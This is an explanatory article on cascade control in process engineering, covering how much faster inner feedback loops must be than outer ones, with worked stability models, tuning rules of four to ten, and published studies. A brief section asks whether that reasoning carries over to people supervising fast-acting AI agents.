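# How much faster inner control loops must be than outer ones, and what this implies for people supervising AI

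## Nested control loops and how their speeds are compared

Cascade control runs a machine or an industrial process with two or more feedback controllers, one nested inside another. The outer controller measures the result people care about, such as the temperature of a product, and sets a target for the inner controller, which moves a valve or drives a motor. Engineers use cascade control in chemical plants, power converters, robots and lifts. They nearly always want the inner loop to be faster than the outer one, and a good part of the design work is deciding how much faster.

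Large chemical plants at first had one human operator for each valve, but this soon became impractical. Cascade control came into wide use in the 1930s. Skogestad (2023) counts it among the three main inventions of process control in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, a survey from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU).

### A heated reactor

For example, a chemical reaction in a tank might run best at 90 °C. Steam heats the tank by flowing through a hollow shell around it, called the jacket. One thermometer sits in the product and another in the jacket. A controller can physically move only a valve on the steam pipe.

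Suppose the product is at 88 °C. The outer controller compares that reading with its setpoint, or target value, of 90 °C. Because the product is two degrees too cold, the controller raises the jacket's setpoint from 110 °C to, say, 114 °C. The inner controller compares the jacket thermometer's reading with the new setpoint and opens the steam valve until the two match. Heat passes from the jacket into the product over the following minutes, and as the product nears 90 °C, the outer controller lowers the jacket's setpoint.

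Both controllers repeatedly measure, compare the measurement with the setpoint, and act on the difference. This cycle is called feedback, and the path it follows, from sensor to controller to valve to process and back to the sensor, is called a loop. The inner loop acts directly on the process by moving the valve, while the outer loop only changes the inner loop's setpoint. O'Reilly's *M8.1. Background*, a textbook module on jacketed reactors, describes the same arrangement, in which the reactor temperature controller's output is the jacket temperature setpoint.

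### Why engineers add the inner loop

A single controller could read the product thermometer and move the steam valve itself, but it can be slow to correct for a disturbance, meaning a change outside its control. Engineering LibreTexts' *Cascade Control* gives the example of a steam-heated exchanger. If a leak, a clogged pipe or a drop in boiler power cuts the steam supply, less steam passes through the same valve opening. A single temperature controller doesn't measure the steam, so it makes no correction until the product has started to cool. An inner loop that measures the steam flow (or, in the reactor, the jacket temperature) can open the valve further while the product is still close to its target.

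Control Guru, a teaching site for process control, quantified the benefit of a cascade for a reactor of the same layout whose jacket carries cooling liquid instead of steam. The liquid normally arrives at 43 °C but occasionally spikes to 50 °C. With a single, aggressively tuned controller, the reactor strayed up to 2 °C either side of its setpoint when the liquid's temperature changed. A cascade kept it within 0.5 °C and cut the settling time from about ten minutes to about eight. The cascade's advantage was limited to resisting disturbances, since a more aggressive single controller could follow a new setpoint just as well.

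The inner loop can correct only what shows up in its own measurement. If the raw material entering the tank turns cold, the jacket temperature may stay exactly on target while the product cools. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cascade and Feedforward Control Schemes* (2006) explains that the outer loop is kept because some disturbances always enter downstream of the inner measurement.

Valves are another reason to nest loops. They stick, and the same stem movement tends to change the flow more when the valve is nearly shut than when it is nearly open, a problem that the control.com textbook chapter *Cascade Control* describes for boiler feedwater. An outer controller connected directly to such a valve would get different results from identical commands. With an inner loop, the outer controller sets a target jacket temperature, and the inner controller adjusts the valve until the jacket reaches it.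 Skogestad points out that if the inner controller acts strongly enough, the relation between the inner setpoint and the measured value hardly depends on the valve.

However, the valve's irregularity still affects the inner loop's speed. In one of Skogestad's examples, when a process starts to respond 50% more strongly to the same input, its loop's time constant falls from 4 seconds to 2.67. A weaker response makes the loop slower. The outer loop can therefore rely on the strength of the inner loop's response, but not fully on its speed. This variation is harmless when the inner loop is faster than it needs to be.

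### Time constant, dead time, bandwidth and damping ratio

The time constant is the usual measure of how quickly something settles. It is the time taken to cover about 63% of the way to a new value. If the jacket's setpoint rises by 10 °C and the jacket gains 6.3 °C in the first minute, its time constant is one minute. For the simplest kind of response the formula is

y(t) = yₛ (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where yₛ is the size of the change in setpoint, y(t) is how much of that change has happened by time t, and τ is the time constant. After two time constants the jacket has covered 86.5% of the distance, after three 95%, and after four 98.2%, which for most practical purposes counts as arrival.

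Dead time is the delay before an action has any visible effect. In Control Guru's reactor, the jacket's outlet temperature began to change 0.25 minutes (15 seconds) after the valve moved, and the reactor temperature began to change after 0.81 minutes (about 49 seconds). Dead time limits how fast a loop can safely be, because a controller that acts strongly during the delay does so before it can detect the effect of its last action. Skogestad recommends choosing a time constant for the controlled loop that is no shorter than the dead time, which for the jacket loop would mean at least 15 seconds.

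Bandwidth expresses a loop's speed as a frequency, roughly that of the fastest back-and-forth movement of the setpoint that the loop can still follow. A simple loop with a time constant of 15 seconds has a bandwidth of 1/15, or about 0.067, radians per second, which is one full swing every 94 seconds. If the setpoint swings much faster than that, the measured value barely moves. For simple loops, the ratio of two bandwidths is the inverse of the ratio of their time constants, so comparing loops by bandwidth is mostly equivalent to comparing them by time constant.

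The damping ratio describes how quickly an oscillation dies out. At 1 or more there is no oscillation. At 0 the oscillation never dies out, and below 0 it grows. For example, if the setpoint of a standard oscillating system rises by 10 °C, with a damping ratio of 0.5 the temperature overshoots by about 1.6 °C, dips about 0.3 °C below the target, and then nearly settles. With a damping ratio of 0.1 it overshoots by about 7 °C, swings back to 5 °C below the target, and keeps oscillating for many cycles.

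### Three meanings of "faster"

The control.com chapter says the inner loop must respond faster than the outer one. Few engineers would disagree, but they use "faster" for three different quantities, and the same piece of equipment can rank differently on each.

One way to compare the loops' speeds is by the lag of the process itself, meaning how long the equipment takes to respond without a controller. In an electric motor, the inner loop controls the current in the coils and the outer loop controls the speed of the shaft. The current changes far more quickly than the speed of a heavy rotor, and *Robust Control Approaches for Minimizing the Bandwidth Ratio in Multi-Loop Control* (2022) notes that this makes the inner loop faster even without an explicit controller.

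In chemical equipment, the inner process is not always faster than the outer one. When Control Guru tested its reactor by moving the valve slightly and recording the response, the jacket had a time constant of 2.3 minutes, slightly longer than the 2.2 minutes for the whole process from valve to reactor temperature. Control Guru suggests that the large volume of reacting liquid may slow the small jacket's response, or that the jacket sensor may be slow. The cascade still cut this same reactor's temperature error by three quarters, because the jacket's much shorter dead time let the inner loop detect disturbances early. An engineer who compared only the time constants might have rejected the cascade.

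Loops can also be compared by their closed-loop time constants, which measure how quickly they respond after tuning. Tuning includes setting the controller's gain, which is how strongly it responds to a given error. A higher gain usually makes the loop faster, up to the limit set by dead time, so the engineer largely chooses the loop's speed. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) separates its layers by adjusting gains until the closed-loop time constants are far enough apart.

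People can also choose loop speeds badly. Slides by Forsman and Skogestad (2025) include recordings from a cascade in which somebody had tried to make the outer loop faster than the inner one, with tuning values of about 15 for the outer loop and 40 for the inner. The loops passed each disturbance back and forth, and the system was nearly unstable.

The last quantity is the sampling or decision interval, which is how often a controller takes a reading and acts on it. It is the easiest of the three to look up and probably the most misleading, because a loop with a short interval can still be slow. A digital controller can read the jacket thermometer every second and still need several minutes to bring the jacket to its setpoint. A long interval does guarantee a slow loop, because the controller can't respond to an error that arises just after a reading until it takes the next one. Control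 Guru's *An Implementation Recipe for Cascade Control* warns that changing the inner controller's sample time can also alter the gain, time constant and dead time of the process that the outer controller manages, in which case the outer controller may also need retuning.

The timescale ratio, R, compares tuned speeds:

R = (closed-loop time constant of the outer loop) / (closed-loop time constant of the inner loop)

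From here on, R has this meaning unless stated otherwise. An R of 5 means that the inner loop is five times faster than the outer one. An R below 1 means that the outer loop is faster, as in Forsman and Skogestad's recordings, where R was about 0.4. Cascades with more than two layers have an R for each neighbouring pair. NTNU's lecture slides *Standard Advanced control elements* give the example of a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling point. Its flow loop has a closed-loop time constant of 15 seconds, the temperature loop above it 150 seconds, and the composition loop at the top 25 minutes, so R is 10 for both pairs.

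### People as the outer loop

Engineers already include people in these diagrams. NTNU's *Supervisory control*, another set of slides, places a manager, a process engineer and an operator, in that order, above the automatic loops and treats the whole stack as a cascade with the slowest layer at the top. The control.com chapter explains control loops by comparing them to an office, where a supervisor who changes course faster than subordinates can finish their assignments will leave them permanently behind the latest orders.

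An AI agent, a program that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions on its own, resembles an inner loop, and the person supervising it resembles an outer one. The person sets the target and checks the work every few minutes or every few hours, while the agent pursues the target by acting every few seconds. These times are decision intervals, and dividing one by the other does not give R. It is an open question whether the engineers' reasoning applies to such a pair and, if it does, what ratio would keep the person's supervision effective.

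Engineers disagree on how much two loops must differ in speed, and an NTNU list of student projects, *Project (and later Master) for Sigurd Skogestad 2023-24*, describes the answer as not clear. Some use a fixed ratio, usually between four and ten. Others calculate a ratio for each system from how strongly its loops affect each other. Still others, as in *Sensitivity-conditioning* (2023), change the fast loop's design so that it needs no particular separation in speed.

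## How two loops of similar speed destabilise each other

An engineer usually tunes the outer loop as if the inner loop reached every new setpoint at once. That assumption is nearly true when R is large. When R is small, the outer controller changes the setpoint again while the inner loop is still responding to the last change, so its corrections take effect late. A correction that takes effect half an oscillation cycle late does the most harm, because the error has changed sign by then and the correction adds to it.

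NTNU's lecture slides *«Advanced» control* describe the two loops as "fighting". In the heated reactor, when steam pressure drops, the inner loop opens the valve to compensate. If the outer controller is also fast, it responds to the dip in the product's temperature caused by the pressure drop and raises the jacket's setpoint, so the product gets too much heat. The outer controller then lowers the setpoint, often by too much.

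Three small models show how close in speed two loops can be before they seriously destabilise each other. All three are linear, so doubling a disturbance doubles the response and changes nothing else.

### A tank with a slightly slow flow loop

In the simplest cascade, the outer loop controls the level in a tank by setting a target for the inflow, and the inner loop moves a valve to meet that target. Vassnes (2024) simulates such a cascade in *Tuning of cascade control systems*, a master's thesis from NTNU. A tank is an integrating process, meaning its level keeps rising as long as more liquid enters than leaves.

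Let h be the level, hₛ its setpoint, q the inflow in excess of the outflow, and qₛ the setpoint for q. If the units are chosen so that the tank's area is 1, three equations describe the system:

τ₂ dq/dt = qₛ − q

dh/dt = q

qₛ = (hₛ − h)/τ₁

The top equation is the inner loop, a single lag with time constant τ₂. The middle one is the tank. The last is the outer controller, which uses proportional action, meaning that its output is proportional to the present error. If the inner loop were instantaneous, the level would approach its setpoint with time constant τ₁, so R = τ₁/τ₂. Combining the three equations gives

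τ₁τ₂ d²h/dt² + τ₁ dh/dt + h = hₛ

which has the same form as the equation for a weight on a spring with friction. Its damping ratio is

ζ = ½√R

At R = 4 the damping ratio is 1, just enough to prevent oscillation. At R = 2 it is 0.71, and the level overshoots by 4% of the change in setpoint. The overshoot rises to 16% at R = 1 and 44% at R = 0.25. In *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook, Åström and Murray (2020) derive the R = 2 equation for a different problem, controlling a single slow process, and consider its 4% overshoot reasonable. For a system this simple, a factor of two is often enough.

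Below R = 4, a stronger outer controller no longer makes the level settle sooner. The swings shrink in proportion to e^(−t/2τ₂), so how quickly they fade depends on τ₂ and not on τ₁. If the flow loop has a time constant of 10 seconds, the swings fade with a time constant of 20 seconds whether the engineer sets τ₁ to 30 seconds or to 5. With the 5-second setting, the level first reaches its target sooner, but it then overshoots further and swings more often.

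This model is stable at every R above zero. The tank delays an oscillation by exactly a quarter of a cycle, and a single lag always delays it by less than another quarter, so the correction is always less than half a cycle late. Real equipment has further lags in its sensors and valves, so stability is no longer guaranteed. In one of Åström and Murray's examples, a proportional controller acts on a process made of three equal lags. The response oscillates more as the gain rises, and the system becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

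### A cart with two integrating controllers

Most industrial controllers add integral action, which accumulates past error and keeps changing the output until the error is zero. Combining proportional and integral action, called PI control, removes the permanent offset that proportional action alone can leave, but it also adds delay.

A motorised cart on a rail needs two such controllers if it must hold an exact position against friction and wind. The outer loop compares the position p with its setpoint pₛ and sets a target speed vₛ. The inner loop compares the speed v with that target and accelerates or brakes the cart. Both processes are integrating, since speed accumulates acceleration and position accumulates speed:

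dp/dt = v

vₛ = (pₛ − p) + ∫(pₛ − p) dt

dv/dt = k(vₛ − v) + k² ∫(vₛ − v) dt

With these gains, each loop has a damping ratio of 0.5 when tested alone. The inner loop's response has the same shape as the outer loop's but is k times faster, so k is the timescale ratio R.

To find out whether the combination is stable, an engineer looks for solutions of the form e^(st). A disturbance dies out if every possible s has a negative real part, and grows if any has a positive one. The possible values of s are the roots of the system's characteristic polynomial, which for the cart is

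s⁴ + ks³ + (k² + k)s² + (k² + k)s + k²

Edward Routh published a test in 1876 that settles the question without solving for the roots. For a polynomial s⁴ + a₃s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀, stability requires that all the coefficients be positive and that a₃a₂a₁ be greater than a₁² + a₃²a₀. For the cart, the second condition is

k(k² + k)² > (k² + k)² + k⁴

Dividing by k² and expanding reduces it to

k³ − k − 1 > 0

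which holds when k is above about 1.32. Two controllers that each work well alone are therefore unstable together when they are equally fast. At k = 1 each full swing is about 1.8 times as large as the one before. *Sensitivity-conditioning* contains this case as an example, with all four gains set to 1, and it too finds the combination unstable.

Unlike the tank, the cart can go unstable, because its outer controller's integral action adds to the delay of the process. The inner loop also amplifies changes in the speed setpoint. When the setpoint swings at close to the inner loop's natural frequency, the actual speed swings by up to 47% more. This hardly matters if the outer loop works at much lower frequencies, but when the two loops have similar speeds, the inner loop amplifies the outer controller's corrections.

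Above the threshold, the cart has a slow oscillation close to the outer loop's own and a fast one close to the inner loop's. Poor separation reduces the damping of the fast one. At k = 2 its damping ratio is 0.17, compared with 0.5 for the inner loop alone, and each swing is a third as large as the last. At k = 4 the damping ratio is 0.37 and each swing is 8% as large as the last. At k = 10 the ratio is 0.45. The slow oscillation is better damped than the outer loop alone, with a damping ratio of 0.65 at k = 2. Somebody watching only a smoothed record of the position might therefore think the cart was well tuned while its motor was working back and forth.

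*Sensitivity-conditioning* shows the same progression in a simulated power converter, which turns direct current into alternating current. Its outer loop controls voltage and its inner loop controls current, both with PI controllers. The simulation starts the converter from zero with each of three sets of inner gains. Judged by the proportional gains, the inner loop was about 1.7, 3.3 and 8.3 times as fast as the outer one. The converter was unstable with the slowest inner loop. With the middle one it was stable, but its overshoot and settling time were unacceptable, and it performed acceptably only with the fastest. The converter became unstable at a higher ratio than the cart, probably because its alternating current adds a coupling between voltage and current that the cart lacks.

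### Dead time in the inner loop

The tank and the cart had no dead time, but almost every real inner loop has some. Suppose the flow in the tank starts to respond 10 seconds after its setpoint changes, then approaches the new value with a time constant of 10 seconds. Vassnes uses this tuning, the fastest that Skogestad recommends, for the inner loop. The outer controller is the same proportional one as before.

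The tank still delays an oscillation by a quarter of a cycle. To find the limit of stability, one looks for the frequency ω at which the inner loop supplies the other quarter. With θ for the dead time, that condition is

ωθ + arctan(ωθ) = π/2

which gives ωθ ≈ 0.86, or one full swing every 73 seconds when θ is 10 seconds. An oscillation at this frequency keeps a constant size if the whole loop returns it at exactly its original strength, and that happens when

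R = 1 / (0.86 × √(1 + 0.86²)) ≈ 0.88

When R is below 0.88, the level swings more and more widely. Above 0.88, the system is stable, and its gain margin is the factor by which the outer controller's gain could rise before the system became unstable. Here that margin is R divided by 0.88, or about 4.5 at R = 4. Vassnes gives a usual minimum margin of 1.7, which this tank reaches at an R of only 1.5.

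A tank that meets the minimum can still oscillate. At R = 2 its damping ratio is 0.33, and the oscillation persists until R reaches about 6.2, compared with 4 without dead time. As a shortcut for such cases, NTNU's slides treat the whole inner loop as dead time, adding its time constant to its delay. For this tank, the shortcut gives a stability limit of 1.27 instead of 0.88, so it is conservative.

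### Where instability begins and where poor damping begins

The table compares the three models at equal values of R. Where a system has several oscillations, the table gives the damping ratio of the least damped one.

| | Tank, no dead time | Cart, two PI controllers | Tank with dead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 0.50 | −0.09 (grows) | 0.05 |
| R = 2 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| R = 4 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
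| R = 10 | no oscillation | 0.45 | no oscillation |
| Stable when R is above | 0 | 1.32 | 0.88 |

The systems that can become unstable do so when their loops run at nearly equal speeds. Poor damping begins at a higher speed ratio, roughly two to four depending on the system, so an engineer who checks only for stability will accept a smaller ratio than one who also needs to limit oscillation. Vassnes says the loops interact and resonate noticeably at a speed ratio of about 3 or less, and the cart's damping ratio at a speed ratio of 3 is 0.31. APMonitor's *Quiz on Feedforward and Cascade Control* marks "2 times as fast" as a wrong answer but adds that it may work in some cases, which also fits the table. The usual advice, given as 3 to 10 times in *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025), starts well above all three stability limits.

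Forsman and Skogestad's nearly unstable cascade had an R of about 0.4. At that ratio, the tank without dead time would have overshot by 35% but remained stable, while the other two models would have been unstable. The stability of a cascade therefore depends on the amount of dead time and the type of controller as well as on R.

R can also fall after tuning, because a weaker process response slows the inner loop. If a partly blocked valve changed the flow by only a quarter as much as usual, R for a tank without dead time would drop from 4 to about 1, and overshoot would rise from zero to 16%. To account for this possibility, Vassnes simulates inner processes with a quarter or a tenth of their normal response.

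### Valves and motors that cannot keep up

Real valves and motors have limits on how far and how fast they can move, which all these calculations leave out. In a lecture at KTH in Stockholm, Johansson describes the effects of these limits as "not predicted by linear control theory", so a linear model may not show them. They matter here because they slow or stop the inner loop during large disturbances, when people most need it.

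A rate limit is the maximum speed at which a device can move. If a valve takes 60 seconds to travel from fully closed to fully open, a 2% movement takes about a second and a 30% movement takes 18 seconds. The valve therefore acts as a slower inner loop when corrections are larger, so R falls as the disturbance grows.

Shinskey (2006), in *The power of external-reset feedback*, simulated this in a level loop. The controller's integral time was half the time the valve needed for a full stroke; the shorter the integral time, the faster integral action builds up. The loop handled a sudden 10% change in load, but a 17% change made the valve fall behind the controller's output. While the valve lagged, the remaining error produced more integral action, which put the valve further behind. This led to a growing cycle that only an operator could stop. Shinskey warns that such a loop gives false confidence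 because it copes well with normal variations.

Shinskey also describes the start-up of a nuclear power plant where pumps supplied water to a boiling-water reactor. The engineers had set the flow controller's integral time to 0.18 minutes, to match how fast they expected the pumps to respond. With one pump running, control was acceptable until a disturbance set off a growing cycle. The records showed that the pump responded much more slowly than expected, and the controller was stable only with an integral time of 1.6 minutes, about nine times as long. The cycle disappeared when several pumps were running, possibly because each then had to change speed by less, so a test with all the pumps on would have missed the fault. Pilots can set off similar cycles in an aircraft when its control surfaces are already moving as fast as they can.

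Saturation, the simpler case, occurs when a device reaches the end of its range. Once the steam valve is fully open, raising the jacket's setpoint has no effect, so the inner loop behaves as if its time constant were infinite. But the outer controller's integral action keeps accumulating error, which engineers call windup. It causes most of its problems after the saturation ends.

Suppose an outer controller's integral action raises the jacket's setpoint by 1 °C per minute for each degree of error. If the steam supply fails for 20 minutes and the product stays 2 °C too cold throughout, the controller will have added 40 °C by the time the steam returns. Unless other conditions have changed, the integral term must lose all 40 °C before the system can settle. It can do so only while the product is too hot, for example by 2 °C for 20 minutes or by 4 °C for 10 minutes. Making the inner loop faster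 would not help, because the excess is stored in the outer controller.

Batch reactors had this problem early on. Operators filled a reactor with cold material with the steam shut off and the temperature controller running, so the controller was fully wound up before heating began. Shinskey explains that the steam valve then stayed wide open until the temperature crossed its setpoint, which made an overshoot certain. In a reaction that produces its own heat, the overshoot could ruin the product. Repeated windup can also lead to a permanent cycle that no retuning of the controller will remove.

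An outer loop can also move the inner loop's setpoint faster than the inner loop can follow, even when nothing has reached the end of its range. McMillan and Vegas, in *Use External Reset Feedback for Cascade Control and Slow Final Control Elements*, call this "outrunning" the inner loop. Integral action keeps pushing the setpoint beyond what is needed because the effect of earlier changes hasn't yet appeared. Once it appears, the controller overcorrects in the opposite direction. The inner loop may lag because of a slow valve or a limit that engineers placed on how quickly its setpoint may change, perhaps to protect equipment.

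McMillan and Vegas note that tuning tests with small steps show nothing wrong in such a loop, because small errors produce changes slow enough for the inner loop to follow. A large upset causes a burst of oscillation that usually dies away eventually, leaving no evidence, and the plant's staff offer what McMillan and Vegas call "creative explanations". Control Global's *Cascade Control Perspective Tips* defines a faster inner loop as one with a shorter dead time and, after the dead time, a higher rate of change. That definition is more useful here than a time constant, which is a poor guide to how fast the loop can make a large move if it was measured with a small step.

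One remedy is to slow the outer controller until it is stable after the largest disturbance anyone can imagine. Shinskey objects that this requires extensive testing, may still miss a case, and makes the controller worse at handling ordinary disturbances. Shinskey, McMillan and Vegas all prefer external-reset feedback. Many controllers form their integral term by feeding their own output back through a lag. In the outer controller, external-reset feedback replaces that output with the measured value of the inner variable, such as the jacket's actual temperature. If the jacket is stuck at 110 °C, the integral term settles at 110 °C and stays there however long the product remains cold, so it has nothing to unwind when the steam returns.

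In Shinskey's level simulation, feeding back the valve's measured position prevented the growing cycle after the same 17% change in load. Shinskey also reports tests on a polymerisation reactor whose thermal time constant varied fourfold with batch size. With external-reset feedback, one set of controller settings worked for every size, though the engineers had expected to need different settings for each. External-reset feedback works only if the inner controller has its own integral action, because otherwise any permanent offset in the inner loop would pass to the outer one. McMillan and Vegas also ask for a feedback measurement that updates at least twice as often as the controller runs, and they reject some digital valve-position signals as too slow.

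External-reset feedback makes the outer controller wait for the inner loop but doesn't speed up the inner loop. Control Global's *Cascade control recommendation tips* (2014) recommends it to prevent bursts of oscillation, but still advises making the inner loop at least four times faster than the outer one. If the inner loop is too slow, the product strays further from its setpoint after a disturbance, even if it no longer oscillates.

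## The case for a fixed ratio of four to ten

Skogestad's rule of thumb for neighbouring loops is an R of at least 4 and preferably 10. An engineer can apply it without modelling how the loops affect each other, which matters in a chemical plant with hundreds of loops. It requires only the two closed-loop time constants, both of which are tuning choices. Skogestad accepts that one controller coordinating everything might do better in theory, but someone would have to build and maintain a detailed process model for it.

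The advice is old, and the recommended ratio varies. Skogestad credits Young (1955) with the warning that loops resonate at a ratio of about 3 or less. Shinskey (1981) recommended at least 4, and two later textbooks, by Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005) and by Smith (2010), recommended at least 5. APMonitor's quiz gives "at least 3 times as fast" as the right answer and treats 10 as more than necessary. Power electronics engineers customarily use 10.

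Greg McMillan, a consultant who has written many books on process control, has used both four and five. *Five Rules*, McMillan's one-page list for engineers, says closed-loop responses should differ by more than a factor of five, while a 2014 McMillan column for Control Global gives a factor of four. The other rules in *Five Rules* apply the number five to different things. A test step should be at least five times the valve's dead band (the range of small commands to which the valve doesn't respond), and a digital controller should run in less than a fifth of the process's dead time or time constant, whichever is longer. In Control Global's *Five rules for helping a middle-aged engineer*, McMillan remarks that five "seems to come up over and over again". It appears to be a general rule of thumb for when one quantity is small enough to ignore beside another, so it matters little whether a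 textbook gives four or five.

Engineers still use the rule. In *Dynamic Modeling, Efficiency Analysis, and Hierarchical Control of Industrial Airborne Pulp Dryers*, Campos-Salazar and Gonzalez-Salazar (2026) simulate a machine that dries wood pulp with hot air. They make its fan-speed loop at least five times faster than the airflow loop above it, but they don't derive that number. For the dryer's other cascade, in which a moisture controller sets the air temperature, they give no ratio and rely on temperature changing much faster than moisture.

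### Why four is the minimum and ten is preferable

Skogestad gives two reasons for a ratio of four. The inner loop has almost reached its new setpoint after four time constants, and two simple loops stop oscillating at that ratio, as the tank without dead time did. He treats the inner loop as a single lag in both arguments, and in the first he also assumes that the outer controller pauses between changes, although most controllers adjust their output continuously. Four is therefore a minimum for a well-behaved inner loop, and an inner loop with dead time may need more.

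The power engineers' reason for ten is that it simplifies the calculation. According to *Robust Control Approaches for Minimizing the Bandwidth Ratio in Multi-Loop Control*, an inner loop that is ten times faster adds so little delay that the designer can treat it as perfect. For a simple inner loop, the delay is easy to work out. When the setpoint swings at the outer loop's bandwidth, the inner loop's response lags behind by an angle of

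arctan(1/R)

where 360° is a full cycle and 180° is the most harmful delay. The lag is 18° at R = 3, 14° at R = 4, 11° at R = 5 and just under 6° at R = 10. Beyond ten there are fewer than 6° left to gain, which is probably why few engineers ask for more.

The same paper used an optimisation method to look for a smaller ratio that would still be stable. It simulated four designs for a power converter. The two with ratios of about 0.01 and 1 failed, and the two with ratios of about 1,000 worked. It tested nothing in between, so the results don't show whether a converter needs a ratio of ten, or even of five.

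Process engineers prefer ten for the more practical reason that equipment changes in service. R halves if the inner process becomes half as responsive, and halves again if the outer process becomes twice as responsive, because that makes the outer loop faster. After both changes, a cascade tuned to an R of 10 would still have an R of 2.5, but one tuned to 4 would have an R of 1, at which the cart with two PI controllers was unstable.

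### Tuning one loop at a time

An engineer who follows the rule can tune the loops separately, usually starting with the innermost and working outward. For a chemical reactor, Control Global recommends beginning with the valve's position controller, moving on to flow and jacket temperature, and leaving the reactor's own temperature until last. At each step, the engineer treats the loop just tuned as a short delay. If someone later retunes the flow loop, the loops outside it should need little or no adjustment, as long as the flow loop is still much faster than they are.

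As the ratio falls, the engineer loses this convenience before the cascade loses stability. Skogestad notes that a cascade can work even with an R below 1 if the engineer tunes the outer controller around the inner loop's actual behaviour, but advises against it, because each later change to the inner controller then affects the tuning of the outer one, and variations in the inner process reach the product. Control Global calls the factor of four an "unofficial cascade rule" and says that engineers who break it can still prevent oscillation, so a cascade that falls slightly short of it is seldom at risk of oscillating.

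### A test with 36 variations of each plant

Vassnes, whose thesis Skogestad supervised, tried to replace the range of four to ten with an exact value for each system. Vassnes tuned the simulated tank's two controllers for the nominal plant, then ran them without retuning on 36 versions of it. The valve's response was normal, doubled or cut to a quarter, and the tank's response was normal, doubled or halved. Each of the two dead times was either normal or longer.

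Every run included a change of setpoint, a disturbance to the tank and a disturbance inside the inner loop. The score combined the accumulated error in the level with the total up-and-down movement of the signal, so it penalised oscillation as well as slowness. Vassnes then searched for the outer time constant with the best average score over the 36 runs.

Much of the ratio is a safety margin against changes in the plant. Vassnes chose the score's weight on movement so that, for one nominal plant with no variations, the best outer time constant would be the one that Skogestad's standard tuning rules recommend, which corresponds to an R of only 1.5. When the score covered all 36 variations, the best R for the same plant rose to 5.5, and when the valve's response could fall to a tenth of normal, it rose to 8.1.

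The table gives results for five nominal plants. The third column is the R that the standard tuning rules would produce. The last column gives results for an outer process that settles by itself, as most temperatures do, instead of the tank.

| Outer dead time | Inner dead time | R with standard tuning (tank) | Best R, valve response down to a quarter | Best R, valve response down to a tenth | Best R, self-settling outer process, down to a quarter |
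|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 11.2 | 13.9 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 18.8 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 5.1 |

Two more plants, in which the tank or the valve responded twice as strongly, gave almost the same results as the first row.

The best ratio for the tank ranged from about 5.5 to 14 when the valve's response could fall to a quarter. Some of that range has little to do with interaction between the loops, because a longer dead time in the tank makes the outer loop slow however fast the inner one is, and so raises the ratio even under the standard tuning. A ratio of 14 may simply result from pairing a fast valve with a slow tank.

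The score worsened steeply as the ratio fell below its best value but gradually as it rose above it, for every plant type that Vassnes plotted. An engineer who is unsure whether a cascade needs a ratio of 5 or 8 should therefore choose 8. Vassnes concluded that 5 was a better lower bound than 4, but found no upper bound and no simple formula for the best ratio.

The lower bound of 5 is less well supported for outer processes that settle by themselves. Four of the seven plants of that kind did best with a ratio below 5, though an engineer who used 5 anyway would lose little, because performance worsens slowly above the best ratio. The scoring also favoured slow outer loops. Vassnes made the disturbance to the tank, the one that only the outer loop can correct, a thirtieth as large as the other two changes, on the grounds that those matter more in a cascade. A plant with frequent disturbances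 that only the outer loop can correct would probably do best with a somewhat lower ratio. Even at the best ratio, the worst of the 36 variations oscillated heavily.

### What a larger ratio improves

Vassnes asked how fast to tune the outer loop of an existing cascade. Almost seventy years earlier, Franks and Worley, two engineers at the instrument maker Minneapolis-Honeywell, had asked how much a cascade improves on a single controller and how the improvement depends on the equipment. Their 1956 paper, *Quantitative Analysis of Cascade Control*, reported results from an analog computer, which represents a process with electrical circuits and its measurements with voltages.

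Franks and Worley's process was a chain of lags. The inner part had a main lag of 10 seconds and two small ones. The outer part had a main lag and a second lag a tenth as long. They set the outer main lag to 0, 2, 5, 10, 30, 50 or 100 seconds, which gave seven ratios of outer to inner main lag, from 0 to 10. For each ratio, they compared a cascade with a single controller, adjusting the settings until each gave its lowest score. This generally took 40 to 50 runs for each disturbance. They calculated the score by multiplying the size of the error by the time since the disturbance and summing the results, so errors that lingered counted most.

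For disturbances inside the inner loop, the cascade's advantage grew with the ratio and reached 2,000 to 1 when the outer lag was ten times the inner one. The score depends on the error's size and on the square of its duration, so an advantage that large could come from an error only about 12.6 times smaller that also died out 12.6 times sooner.

For setpoint changes, by contrast, the cascade scored five times better than the single controller when the two main lags were equal, but only three times better at a ratio of 10. For disturbances entering the outer part of the process, the relative advantage was also greatest when the lags were equal. Control Global explains that a long inner lag can favour a cascade because the lag delays every correction from a single controller, whereas a cascade encloses it in the inner loop and largely removes it from the outer loop's path. When the inner lag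 is already very short, there is less delay to remove.

These results are consistent with the rule of four to ten, because Franks and Worley compared the lags of the equipment, not the speeds of the tuned loops. Feedback shortens the inner lag, so the inner loop can be several times faster than the outer one even when the two processes have equal lags. But the results also show that more separation helps most against disturbances that the inner loop can detect, and much less with a new setpoint or a disturbance further downstream.

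For a steam-heated reactor with lags of 3.2 and 10 minutes, a ratio of about 3, Franks and Worley estimated that a cascade would score 400 times better after a change in the steam supply, 7.4 times better after a change in the mass of product, and 3.6 times better after a change of setpoint. The cascade made almost no difference when they simulated start-up, a setpoint change of 70% of full scale. The controllers' output was at its limit for most of the start-up, and about 95% of the score accumulated while it was there.

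The figures are closer to best cases than to forecasts. Franks and Worley optimised the settings separately for each kind of disturbance, while a working controller normally uses one set for all of them. They also left out dead time and warned that, in marginal cases, their approximations could outweigh the expected improvement.

### When the equipment cannot meet the rule

Some engineers apply the rule to the process before choosing any tuning. McMillan, in *Ask the Automation Pros*, a question-and-answer column, asks that the inner process have both a dead time and a time constant five times shorter than the outer one's. In the same column, Russ Rhinehart gives a version that some engineers use, with θ for dead time and τ for the time constant:

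(θ + 3τ) for the inner process < ⅕ × (θ + 3τ) for the outer process

Control Guru's reactor fails both tests badly, even though a cascade worked well there. The sums are nearly equal, at 7.15 minutes for the jacket and 7.41 for the whole process.

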